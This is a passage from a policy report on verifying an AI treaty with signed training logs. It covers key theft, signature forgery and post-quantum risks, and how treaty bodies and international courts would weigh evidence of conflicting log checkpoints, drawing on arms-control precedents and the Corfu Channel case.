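Larger groups of witnesses make collusion harder. In Syta and colleagues' tests, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds, and their combined signature was roughly 100 bytes. If more than 3,000 witnesses check each entry, up to 1,000 could collude and still be unable to rewrite the log's history. A treaty could recruit universities and companies alongside governments, but a large group would give little protection if one bloc controlled most of its members. Syta and colleagues' design also allows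 rules based on groups of witnesses. A treaty might require two signatures from each of three rival blocs, although each bloc could then stop the log by refusing to sign.

A thief might also submit a checkpoint to the witnesses before the laboratory submits its own. If the thief's checkpoint extended the last one they had approved, honest witnesses would sign it and then reject the laboratory's next genuine checkpoint. The log would stop until someone resolved the conflict, so the treaty would need a recovery procedure. But the laboratory would learn at once that somebody else had its key, and the time of the rejection would be on record.

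### Who should bear the risk of theft?

The treaty has to decide who suffers when nobody can establish whether a theft took place. Three simple rules have quite different effects:

| Rule | If a rival stole the key | If the operator leaked its own key |
|---|---|---|
| The operator answers for every signature | An innocent operator suffers | The leak gains it nothing |
| The accuser must disprove theft | An innocent operator is safe | The leak will usually succeed |
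| The operator answers for every signature made before it reports the loss | An innocent operator answers only for the time before its report | The leak can't excuse earlier signatures |

Chrome in effect applies the rule in the top row, which is reasonable when the penalty is the loss of one replaceable log. US law on bank cards is closer to the rule in the bottom row. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a customer who reports a lost card within two business days of noticing the loss owes at most $50 for a thief's withdrawals, while one who reports later may owe up to $500.

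A treaty could require operators to report a suspected key theft within 24 hours of discovering it or of a witness warning them about a strange checkpoint. This deadline is realistic, since DigiCert announced the CT2 compromise the same day it found out. The key would become invalid once the operator reported the theft, but checkpoints that witnesses had already signed would remain valid. An operator that reported on time would still be responsible for the conflicting log and for poor security, but it would not be held responsible for deceit unless other evidence suggested it. If it missed the deadline, it would lose the benefit of the doubt.

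The reporting deadline can't start at the time of the theft, because the owner may not notice a skilled theft. The penalty for reporting shouldn't be heavy either, or operators will keep quiet and hope that nobody uses the key.

### Could somebody have forged the signature?

A forger would have to break the signature algorithm, which would expose every key of the same type. Forgery leaves no trace on the operator's systems, so module counters and server records can't show how it happened. New algorithms sometimes fail quickly. J. M. Pollard broke one of the two signature schemes in Simmons's 1985 paper within a week of Simmons presenting it.

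On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA called the threat significant in a separate notice that day. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and will not publish their methods. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, by mid-2027.

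Chrome's next step hints at which algorithms are in doubt. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting certificate companies' keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common elliptic-curve signature algorithm. Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026) estimates that about one in four current web certificates were issued under such keys. The replacements must use RSA or P-384, a larger elliptic curve, so Google apparently still trusts both for now. The rule doesn't show that anyone can forge P-256 signatures, and it covers certificate companies, not logs. But many certificate logs also sign with P-256, and a treaty log built from their software might too.

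The secrecy would cause trouble in a treaty dispute. Suppose that in 2027 the United States accuses a Chinese laboratory of a violation, based on two P-256 signatures. China could reply that American companies know of an undisclosed flaw and consulted the US government on what to reveal. China would not have to explain how the alleged forgery worked. Other governments could not easily dismiss the argument, even if the flaw had nothing to do with P-256.

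The same defence would be weak against ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature that C2SP recommends for checkpoints. The two companies say their findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and ML-DSA is one of these. Anthropic had separately published four AI-generated papers on the mathematics behind ML-DSA on 30 November. One describes a new quantum attack on it, but Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support ML-DSA's security.

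A post-quantum signature scheme is not necessarily safe. In July, Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, another such scheme, which no production system was using. Treaty engineers should also avoid inventing their own formats. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes how AI agents found failures in eight published designs, including a signature hash that gave the same value to two readable messages of the same length. The underlying mathematical assumptions held, but the designs misused them. A badly designed format for log entries could fail in a similar way even if SHA-256 is sound.

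No published 2026 result mentioned here breaks SHA-256. The secret findings probably don't either, because SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, has versions that rely on SHA-256. This isn't conclusive, because SLH-DSA might survive an attack that finds two inputs with the same hash, while a log would not. For two checkpoints of the same size, however, the proof of equivocation depends only on the signatures.

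Quantum computers remain a future threat to the older algorithms. The quantum-computer maker IonQ estimated in September 2026 that 20,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve signature key in under 26 days. The company Alice & Bob estimated that 22,593 of its error-suppressing "cat" qubits could break RSA-2048 in three days (Ivezic 2026, *Alice & Bob*). No such machine exists yet. Replacing keys every two weeks would not solve the problem, because a forger could still recover an old key and backdate a checkpoint.

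### How old evidence can survive a broken algorithm

Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, calls this attack "harvest-now, forge-later". An attacker copies signed records today and forges or disowns them once the signature algorithm fails. Kao's company makes audit logs for AI in medicine and finance, where customers keep records for 10 to 30 years. A treaty dispute could also involve old records, since it could easily concern a training run from a decade earlier.

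A break in the signature algorithm has the same effect as every operator leaking its key. As with a leaked key, the remedy is to prove that the signature existed before the break. Suppose a laboratory signs a checkpoint with P-256 in January 2027, and the next day an inspectorate signs the checkpoint and the laboratory's signature together with ML-DSA. If in 2029 someone publishes a way to forge P-256 signatures, the inspectorate can still show that this one existed in 2027. The laboratory would have to argue that a forger already had the method then, or that the inspectorate backdated its own signature. Signatures from several rival states would make backdating hard to believe.

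For new records, Kao proposes signing with both an older algorithm and a post-quantum one. A forger would then have to break both, provided that inspectors reject any checkpoint missing either signature.

Old records can all be signed again with a post-quantum key in a trusted environment. In a treaty, the laboratory should not do this alone, because it could leave out a history it wanted to hide. Another option is to combine many old records in a Merkle tree and sign only the root. If an inspectorate collected one checkpoint a minute, or 1,440 a day, signing each with ML-DSA-44 would add about 12.7 gigabytes over ten years, while signing one root a day would add less than 9 megabytes. To prove later that a checkpoint was in the day's collection, the inspectorate would need at most 11 hashes, or 352 bytes. It could also have rival states sign the root without showing them any of the checkpoints.

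Kao proves that his design prevents equivocation even by an attacker with a quantum computer, but he defines equivocation more narrowly, as presenting two different logs with the same summary. His theorem doesn't cover an operator that signs two different summaries, as in the treaty case, so inspectors would still need to compare checkpoints.

These methods work only if the new signature is added before anyone can forge the old one. Nobody outside the two companies and the US government knows whether P-256 signatures can already be forged. Inspectorates should therefore countersign any checkpoints they hold that use the older algorithms now, including those nobody has disputed yet.

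## How would the evidence be brought before a treaty body?

An accuser would submit a file of a few kilobytes, which every government could check on its own computers within a day. The rest of the case would take much longer, because existing arms control treaties handle accusations through private talks, requests for clarification, inspections and finally a vote. A government may vote against a finding even if its own engineers have verified the proof.

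### What the accuser would submit

Suppose an inspectorate holds two conflicting checkpoints from a laboratory's log, one covering 5,000 entries and the other 5,200. Its file might contain the following:

```
log             lab-a/activity-log
public key      treaty key register, entry 17
checkpoint A    5,000 entries (original file)
checkpoint B    5,200 entries (original file)
extra hashes    at most 14
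specification   treaty log format, version 2
A received      9 May, 10:14 UTC, at the laboratory
B received      11 May, 16:40 UTC, from the laboratory's server
```

Each delegation checks the signatures with the key from its own copy of the treaty's register, not one supplied by the accuser. The checkpoints have to be the original files because a signature covers exact bytes. If a word processor changed a single line ending, a genuine signature would fail the check.

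The specification tells everyone how to compute the hashes and check the signatures, and an imprecise one could cause years of argument. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a report from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, gives an example from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The English text used the term radioactive "debris" and the Russian text used "osadki". Both texts were authentic, but the words had slightly different meanings, so the parties disputed whether the Soviet Union breached the treaty when its underground tests leaked only radioactive gas across the border. A log treaty could reduce this risk by including worked examples of valid and invalid proofs. If a delegation's software handled all the examples correctly but rejected the accuser's file, the delegation would have to show which step of the calculation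 failed.

Small states would gain the most from being able to check the evidence themselves. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Edward Ifft, a retired US official who helped run on-site inspections, asks how a country like Bolivia is supposed to judge technical allegations about Iran. He writes that many smaller states rely on a treaty's staff or executive council to reach conclusions for them. Bolivia would need only a laptop and a short program to verify conflicting checkpoints, but it would still depend on others to learn what the missing entries recorded.

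The last two lines of the file record how the accuser obtained each checkpoint, which matters if the laboratory says that someone stole its key. The laboratory could hardly blame a thief for a checkpoint if its escort for the inspectors had signed a receipt when handing it over. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had a similar procedure for inspection reports. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the inspectors' team leader and a member of the host's escort both signed a factual report after each inspection, and each side kept an original. The inspectors could add "ambiguities" to the report, and the host could add clarifications.

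### Evidence from an intelligence service

An intelligence service might get checkpoint B from an employee of the laboratory or by intercepting another country's copy. Ifft suggests that governments use secret information to point inspectors towards suspicious sites without revealing how they got it, although he admits that such hints are less credible than open evidence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States promised UN inspectors incriminating information about Iraqi weapons. Ifft writes that it didn't provide what it had promised, either because it released only part of the information or because the information didn't exist.

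A signed checkpoint avoids much of this problem, because its signature is valid no matter who presents it. But if the laboratory claims that its signing key was stolen, a service that won't explain where it got checkpoint B can't show that it didn't use the stolen key to make the checkpoint itself. The service could at least prove when it had the checkpoint by having a neutral witness sign and date a hash of it on the day it arrived. It could also tell a small panel of neutral experts, in confidence, how it got the checkpoint. A treaty might allow an anonymous checkpoint to trigger an inquiry, but require evidence of its origin before anyone concludes that the laboratory signed it.

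Submitting a checkpoint can also expose the source. A laboratory that suspects a leak could prepare a slightly different history for each person with access, and the root hash in the submitted checkpoint would identify the leaker. Even if everyone sees the same history, a log that signs one checkpoint a minute would let the laboratory work out roughly when somebody copied the checkpoint. The service may therefore prefer to tell inspectors where and when to request the checkpoint, so that they can collect it themselves.

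The treaty should state that such evidence is admissible. Ifft recalls that the drafters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty debated this vigorously before agreeing that a request for an inspection could rely on technical information from a state's own monitoring, if the state had obtained it consistently with international law. New START also protected the monitoring itself: Article X, in the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), forbade each party to interfere with the other's satellites and similar systems or to hide treaty-limited weapons from them. An equivalent rule for logs would forbid an operator to block foreign monitors from fetching checkpoints. Such a rule would be new in a treaty with many members. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026),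 examined 33 arms control treaties and found that all ten clauses against interference and all seven against concealment were in bilateral treaties.

### Private talks between two parties

Under a treaty between two countries, the accuser would normally go first to a joint commission. For New START, this was the Bilateral Consultative Commission. *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a fact sheet from the US State Department's verification bureau, explains that the commission could resolve compliance questions, had to meet at least twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise, and kept its work confidential. Either party could call a session and put any question on the agenda.

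The United States and the Soviet Union set more useful deadlines in the 1991 *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, part of START, the forerunner of New START. A party with an urgent compliance concern could request a special session. The accused party had seven days to accept the proposed date or suggest another up to ten days after it. The session could last up to 30 days. If the accuser proposed meeting a week after its request, the session would have to begin by day 17 and end by day 47.

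The accuser could also propose a way to resolve the concern, such as a special-access visit to the site, and the accused could accept it or offer an alternative. If they agreed on a method, they could skip the session. Two governments might settle a log dispute this way if the laboratory handed over both versions of the first entry where its histories differ. The channel for AI incidents that the United States announced after the September 2026 summit could carry such a request even without a treaty.

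Confidential talks let a laboratory explain itself to one rival without revealing its work to everyone else. But drafters should be careful about copying New START's secrecy rules. Article VII let each party publish data about its own weapons but required both parties' agreement to publish most information obtained through the treaty. Under such a rule, an accused state could stop its accuser from publishing the conflicting checkpoints. Checkpoints should be exempt because they reveal little more than the size of a log.

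A two-party commission has nobody to break a tie. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN research institute UNIDIR and the London research group VERTIC, notes that such bodies can deadlock, which leaves the accuser to take its own measures or withdraw from the treaty.

A party can also refuse to attend. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the United States proposed an emergency session of the treaty's commission in March 2023, shortly after Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty. Russia promptly refused, and the commission did not meet that year or the next. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Sobhan, *New START*, 2026).

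### Treaties with a standing organisation

Treaties with many members usually have permanent staff and an executive council of governments. UNIDIR and VERTIC describe a typical sequence that starts with direct talks and continues with an investigation, an inspection, a decision by the council or all the parties, and, as a last resort, a referral to the United Nations. Existing organisations differ in who can start a case and how many votes it takes to continue it.

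At the IAEA, inspectors can start a case without a government making an accusation first. Under Article XII.C of the agency's statute, they report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and must report it to the UN Security Council. Treaty inspectors who collected two conflicting checkpoints could report them in the same way.

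The Chemical Weapons Convention gives individual states more initiative. A state can ask another to clarify a suspicious matter, and the answer is due within ten days. It can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site where it suspects a violation. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. UNIDIR and VERTIC call this a "red light" rule. The test-ban treaty has a "green light" rule, under which at least 30 of its 51 council members must vote for an inspection within 96 hours.

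The difference matters most when many governments would rather not take sides. Under the chemical convention, an accuser can get its inspection if 11 council members decline to vote against it. Under the test-ban treaty, 22 members can prevent an inspection by abstaining or staying away. The chemical convention's red light suits conflicting checkpoints better. The main reason for letting a council stop an inspection is that the request may be frivolous or abusive, and any member can detect most such requests by verifying the proof. Verification would not detect a proof that the accuser had made with a stolen key.

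The test-ban organisation is the closest model for handling the data. Its monitoring system, when complete, will have 337 facilities that detect explosions or sample the air for radioactivity. The stations sign their data digitally, so states can check that nobody has altered it on the way. The organisation's data centre in Vienna distributes the results and helps states analyse them, but the states decide whether a test took place. The treaty has not entered into force.

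According to GCSP, the test-ban treaty and the chemical convention both prohibit the technical staff who analyse the data from drawing conclusions about compliance. Inspection teams under bilateral treaties were similarly limited and could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". Ifft explains that this limit makes their fieldwork less confrontational and leaves the judgment to people who may have information from other sources.

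A log treaty should keep this division between staff and council but let the staff certify whether two checkpoints conflict, since that is a matter of calculation. The council would still decide everything else. If the staff could not certify a conflict, an ally of the accused could use up the council's first meeting by disputing the arithmetic.

### How inspectors tested North Korea's and Iran's explanations

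North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. The treaty gave it 18 months to conclude an inspection agreement with the IAEA, but it took seven years. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors then took samples from the equipment, and analysts used them to work out when the separation had happened.

Their method resembles a clock that starts at separation. The chemical process removes americium from the plutonium. Afterwards one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly decays into new americium, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. If r is the ratio of americium to remaining plutonium-241, the time since separation is approximately:

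```
t = 14.3 years × log₂(1 + r)
```

A ratio of 1 to 10 therefore means about two years since separation. Material from one operation should give one date, but the North Korean samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The government couldn't revise the record in the particles after making its declaration, much as a log's operator can't revise the record fixed by a signed root.

The analysis showed within about nine months that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium North Korea had produced. To find out, the inspectors asked in February 1993 to visit two sites they believed held waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and the next month announced that it would leave the treaty. The United States used satellite images to support the accusation, but UNIDIR and VERTIC report that the Security Council did not act on the non-compliance. A separate deal froze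 North Korea's nuclear activities in return for a promise of two power reactors and oil. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The Iranian case shows that physical evidence can be misleading at first. In 2003, IAEA samples from an enrichment plant at Natanz and from the workshop that inspectors had waited months to enter contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said that it had never made such material and that the particles had arrived on centrifuge parts bought abroad. To test this, the agency needed similar parts from the supplier country for comparison, and Pakistan provided some in May 2005. That September, the IAEA reported that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of most of the highly enriched particles. The agency still couldn't explain all the contamination, especially the low-enriched uranium particles.

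Although Iran had concealed its centrifuge work for years, concluding from the first samples that it was making bomb-grade uranium would have been largely wrong. Establishing this took about two years, mostly because the comparison parts were in another country. If a laboratory blames a software fault, checking its claim may likewise depend on records held by a foreign cloud company. A log treaty should therefore require every party to make its companies hand over relevant records by a fixed date.

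A joint experiment can settle a dispute faster than argument. The United States suspected that some Soviet underground tests had exceeded a limit of 150 kilotons, while European experts thought they had not. The Americans had based their estimates on tests in Nevada, where, GCSP explains, the rock absorbs more of an explosion's energy than at the Soviet site. The same seismic signal therefore meant a smaller explosion in the Soviet Union. In 1988 each country hosted one explosion and let the other measure it on site. Similarly, if a party blamed conflicting log checkpoints on a fault, the two sides could try to reproduce that fault together.

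If the accused controls all the evidence, a false explanation can last much longer. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 64 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the government blamed infected meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the anthrax had leaked from a biological weapons plant. An honest state also needs outside evidence. When instruments detected a small tremor near Russia's Arctic test site in August 1997, further data and talks with the United States showed that it was an earthquake.

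In the plutonium case, the particles were still readable two years after the event. Server records and temporary files might last only weeks.

### Why a valid proof can still divide a council

GCSP points out that executive councils are political bodies, so considerations unrelated to the dispute can prevent action against a guilty party. When the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, 22 members voted in favour, one voted against and 12 abstained. Referral to the Security Council may achieve little, because any of its five permanent members can veto a response. Two of them, the United States and China, are also the countries most likely to have a large laboratory accused under an AI treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council and the General Assembly in 2003, but neither had acted when Ifft wrote about it two years later.

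An ally of the accused could accept that the key signed both checkpoints and still vote against a finding of deceit, saying, sincerely or not, that a fault or a stolen key might be responsible. The council should therefore vote separately on each claim in the accusation, starting with whether the checkpoints conflict. A government that rejected a valid proof of conflict would embarrass itself, since any engineer could show that it was wrong. On the other claims, it would at least have to say which ones it doubted.

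Graded wording can help a council agree, but it can also hide disagreement. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2009), the United States adds a caveat such as "likely violation" or "highly probable violation" to its own findings about other countries when the data or the obligation is unclear.

The State Department's 2025 report on New START states without qualification that Russia failed to comply with its duties to admit inspectors, provide data and attend the commission. The report is much more cautious about the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. It says Russia "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number during parts of 2024 and calls this a "serious compliance concern", although the United States had high confidence that there was no large-scale excess. The inspections and data that Russia withheld would have reduced the uncertainty.

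A finding about a log could follow the same pattern. It could state without qualification that the operator's key had signed conflicting checkpoints, and then grade how likely it was that the operator had hidden a training run. The treaty should define the grades in advance. Suppose "likely" meant a probability above 70 per cent and "highly probable" meant one above 95 per cent. In the earlier illustration, the accuser put the probability of deceit at 99.6 per cent and the ally put it at 71 per cent. They would choose different grades, but could both sign a finding that deceit was likely. The penalty would be a separate decision.

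### Could a case begin without an accuser?

In a proposal that came out of a research event at Uppsala University in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues call for a new international agency to monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services continuously. An anomaly in computing activity would trigger an inspection without any state's request. They argue that verification can't depend on a state being willing to accuse, because states have tended not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator.

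They base their case for an international agency partly on how earlier treaties worked. Bilateral treaties in their data nearly always relied on the parties' own inspectors, while multilateral treaties used an organisation's inspectors 47 per cent of the time. They argue that an organisation's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The same should be true of an automatic alarm, if the parties agree on what sets it off.

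They leave open how to calibrate the triggers, which is a serious difficulty for computing anomalies. By their figures, the IAEA covers more than 1,300 facilities and carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. If an AI agency tested each of 1,300 sites daily, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 tests, it would get about 475 false alarms a year. If it raised the threshold to avoid them, it might miss a forbidden run that grew gradually.

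Conflicting checkpoints need no threshold, because the proof is either valid or invalid. Any witness, including a university, could submit the proof, so no small country would have to accuse a powerful one. Software faults would still trigger some inspections, but probably few, judging by the record of certificate logs.

If any pair of conflicting checkpoints automatically triggered a full inspection, a rival would have another reason to steal a signing key. A full inspection should therefore require both checkpoints to have enough witness signatures. If either lacked them, the inspectors would examine only the signing device and the records of its use.

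The agency would still need its other monitoring to find undeclared chips and to detect logs that are consistent but false. No trigger can force a government to let inspectors in. The trigger's main benefit is political, because the accused government's allies would have to vote openly to stop an inspection that the rules had already started.

### A workable sequence

A treaty could combine START's deadlines with the chemical convention's voting rule. The time limits below run from the day on which someone files the proof:

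| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | The treaty's staff send the file to all parties. The operator must preserve both histories, its server records and the signing device. |
| Day 2 | The staff certify or reject the proof. Delegations run their own checks. |
| Day 4 | Inspectors arrive to copy the histories and records and to seal the device, unless three-quarters of the council has voted to stop them. |
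| Day 7 | The accused party gives its explanation and opens both versions of the first entry that differs. |
| Day 17 | Private talks begin, at the latest. |
| Day 30 | Other parties hand over relevant records from cloud companies and suppliers. |
| Day 47 | The talks end and the inspectors report the facts. |
| Day 60 | The council votes separately on each question. |
| Day 180 | The council votes again on any question that it left open. |

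The inspectors copy the records before the explanation is due so that the operator has less opportunity to change them to fit its account. To protect industrial and military secrets, the copies could stay at the laboratory in a container sealed by both sides. The inspectors would open only the parts they needed to test the explanation.

Two months should be enough to examine a restored backup or a misdirected test machine. It may not be enough to re-run part of a large training job, so the sequence includes a second vote. If the accused cooperates but a foreign company is late with its records, the council could extend the deadline for the question that depends on those records.

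If the accused refuses to admit the inspectors on day 4, the council could record the refusal as a separate breach, as the State Department did when Russia stopped admitting inspectors under New START. The council could do this without knowing what the missing entries contained.

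## How would a court weigh the evidence?

A court would probably accept two conflicting checkpoints as proof that one key signed two histories, since its own experts could verify this. It would want far more evidence before finding that a government hid a forbidden training run. Judging by past cases, an accuser has a better chance of proving a lesser charge, such as that the state failed in its duty to keep a single log or report a stolen key.

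### Consent and the dispute clause

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if the states involved have consented. They may consent in advance, through a treaty clause or a general declaration, or after the dispute has begun, through a special agreement. Neither the United States nor China has a general declaration in force. Both also have reservations to the clause in the Genocide Convention that sends disputes to the Court. China does not consider itself bound by the clause, and the United States requires its specific consent in each case. A log treaty could forbid such reservations, but the United States and China, the two members it needs most, might then refuse to join.

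The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) shows that the wording of the consent matters too. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 men died. The two governments agreed to ask the Court whether Albania was responsible and whether there was "any duty to pay compensation". On the last day of argument, Albania objected that the agreement didn't let the Court fix the amount. The Court disagreed, but only after working out from two years of correspondence and pleadings what the parties must have meant. The dispute clause in a log treaty should therefore list the questions a court may decide, including what an operator owes if it loses.

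A narrow jurisdiction clause also limits what the court can decide. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), usually called the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice had jurisdiction only under the Genocide Convention, so it could rule on genocide but not on war crimes. Under a clause limited to the log treaty, the Court could likewise rule on a false log history but not on, for example, the hacking that exposed it.

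Only states can be parties before the Court, so the accused would be the laboratory's government. Its hearings are normally public. An arbitral tribunal can sit in private, which suits a case involving industrial and military secrets, and a treaty can prevent a government from blocking the arbitration. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, an outside official appoints the missing arbitrators if one side refuses to. A tribunal formed this way heard the Philippines' case against China and ruled in 2016, though China took no part and rejected the ruling.

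Neither kind of court acts quickly. The International Court of Justice can order a state to preserve evidence before hearing the main case, as it did in The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar. That order came about ten weeks after The Gambia applied, and a similar delay may be too long to save a laboratory's temporary server records.

### What the Court admits

The International Court of Justice has few rules that exclude evidence. It usually admits what the parties submit and then decides how much weight to give it. In the Corfu Channel case, it even accepted documents from Yugoslavia, which was not a party but wanted to refute a British claim about its navy. The Court admitted them with reservations, because nobody could hold Yugoslavia to account for them, and gave no opinion on their value. The government of a cloud company's home country might send records in the same way, and a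 court might treat them with the same caution.

The Court was stricter about form. It refused to receive a photographic copy of an extract from a document unless the party offering it filed the full original. That rule suits checkpoints, whose signatures fail if a single byte changes.

An accuser may have obtained a checkpoint illegally, for example by breaking into a server. The British navy did something similar three weeks after the explosions, when it swept the strait against Albania's express wishes and cut 22 mines loose. Britain argued that it had to secure the evidence before somebody removed it. The Court rejected this as "a policy of force" that only the most powerful states could use, and found unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. Yet it relied throughout on the mines from the sweep, and imposed no sanction beyond declaring the violation. A court might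 likewise condemn the break-in but still use the stolen checkpoint as evidence. The judgment doesn't settle this, because the Court did not rule on whether to exclude the mines.

### Court-appointed experts

A party's own engineers can testify, but the Court wants to hear them as witnesses whom the other side can question. It said so in its 2010 Pulp Mills judgment, after Argentina and Uruguay had let some of their scientists speak as part of their legal teams.

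The Court can also appoint its own experts. In the Corfu case, it chose three naval officers, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, and asked them whether somebody could have laid the mines without the Albanian coastguards noticing. Their first report didn't fully satisfy the judges, so the Court sent them to the scene. On a moonless night in January 1949, they watched from an Albanian look-out post as a blacked-out motor ship, 27 metres long, went past. They heard its engine at 1,800 metres and could see it up to about 1,900 metres away. Both governments' experts attended the tests, and both governments commented on the reports.

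Three cryptographers from neutral countries could check an inconsistency proof in an afternoon, but they would be more useful for testing the accused's explanation, for example by supervising an attempt to reproduce a claimed software fault.

### The burden and standard of proof

In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice followed the ordinary rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. An accuser would have to prove that the checkpoints conflict and whatever it alleges about the cause. The accused would have to prove any facts it asserts, such as a theft on a particular night.

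The rule has some flexibility. In the 2010 Diallo case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Court noted that a claimant often can't prove that officials failed to do something, while the officials can usually produce papers showing that they did it. Similarly, an inspectorate can't prove that a laboratory never reported a lost key to its own government, but the government could easily produce the report if there was one.

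The standard of proof rises with the seriousness of the charge. In the Bosnian case, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had taken place and that Serbia was responsible for it. For the lesser charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. The Court did not express either standard as a percentage.

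The difference helped decide the outcome. The Court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, but it did not attribute their acts to Serbia. It did find that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide and had failed to cooperate fully with the international tribunal prosecuting the crimes.

No court has decided how grave it would be to hide a training run from treaty inspectors. It is surely less grave than genocide, but a finding of deliberate deceit could have serious consequences, so a court would probably want something close to the higher standard of proof. If the treaty makes signing two conflicting histories a breach in itself, that is a much milder charge, and the accuser can prove it more completely than almost any other fact put before an international court.

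Intent would be the hardest element to prove. Under the Bosnian judgment, a pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent only if it could point to nothing else. If a court applied that test to deceit, an accuser who showed that allies received one history and rivals another would also have to rule out a fault in one regional data centre, which could have the same effect. In the earlier illustration, the possibility of such a fault lowered the probability of deceit from 98 to 88 per cent, and 88 per cent is unlikely to satisfy a court that demands conclusive evidence.

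### What the Court inferred in Corfu Channel

The Corfu judgment is the closest precedent for a case in which the accused controls the place where the evidence is. Britain made three charges, each less serious than the one before. The first was that Albania had laid the mines itself. The International Court of Justice set this charge aside because Albania had no navy and Britain offered no evidence.

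The second was that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's agreement. A former Yugoslav officer, Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two minesweepers, which left port about four days before the explosions. The Court found that his account, even if true, fell short of proof because he hadn't seen anyone lay the mines. It treated what other people had told him as mere allegation. It wanted more certainty for a charge of such "exceptional gravity". An employee who says that colleagues talked about a second log would face the same difficulty.

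Britain's last charge was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. The Court held that a state does not necessarily know about every unlawful act on its territory, and that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself create a presumption of responsibility or shift the burden of proof. But a state asked for an explanation by another can't simply plead ignorance, and may have to say what its own inquiries found. Since the victim often can't get direct evidence from inside another country, it may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, though the inferences must still "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

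The Court then considered Albania's behaviour and whether the minelaying could have been seen from the coast. Albania had watched the strait closely and had fired in the direction of British cruisers that May. After the sweep, it protested to the UN about the British ships but not about the minefield, although laying mines there without its consent would have gravely violated its sovereignty. It never set up an inquiry into the explosions, though Greece did so at once. The minelaying would have taken at least two hours, partly within 500 metres of the shore, and the experts concluded that coastguards keeping a normal look-out must have noticed it.

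The Court held, by eleven votes to five, that Albania was responsible for the explosions. It didn't need to know who had laid the mines, because Albania had a duty to warn ships about a danger it knew of. Albania's coastguards had reported the British squadron almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody sent a warning.

Judge Zoričić disagreed. He pointed out that the experts' conclusion assumed normal weather and normal look-outs, but nobody knew when the mines had been laid, let alone what the weather was then. He also thought that a new government with no diplomatic experience might behave oddly without being guilty. The same could be true of an agency running a treaty log for the first time.

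### Exclusive control of a signing key

A signing key ties its owner to an act more closely than control of a coastline does. Any state with a suitable ship could have laid the mines, and the Court never learned which one did. But only someone with the key could have signed a checkpoint, unless the signature algorithm has failed.

But exclusive control is harder to establish for a signing key than for a strait, because a thief can copy a key without the owner noticing. The special agreement itself placed the explosions in Albanian waters, whereas a laboratory accused of equivocation would deny that it alone had the key. The accuser would therefore have to show exclusive control before asking the court to infer anything from it. Records from the signing device, such as its signature counter, would help. Without such evidence, the Corfu reasoning supports only a demand for an explanation.

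A court could follow the Corfu judgment quite closely. It would first consider how the laboratory behaved. A laboratory would be behaving as Albania did if it never investigated, or if it complained loudly about how a rival obtained a checkpoint but not about the thief who, if the laboratory is innocent, must have its key. The court would then ask whether somebody could have signed and distributed the second history without the laboratory noticing. That would depend largely on whether the history came from the laboratory's own server. Judge Zoričić's objection would often be weaker here, because witness signatures could establish the dates.

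The accuser could then win without proving who signed, but only if the treaty creates a duty like Albania's duty to warn, such as a deadline for reporting faults and lost keys. A state that knew of a fault or lost key and didn't report it by the deadline would be in breach even if a thief had signed the checkpoint.

### When a state withholds its records

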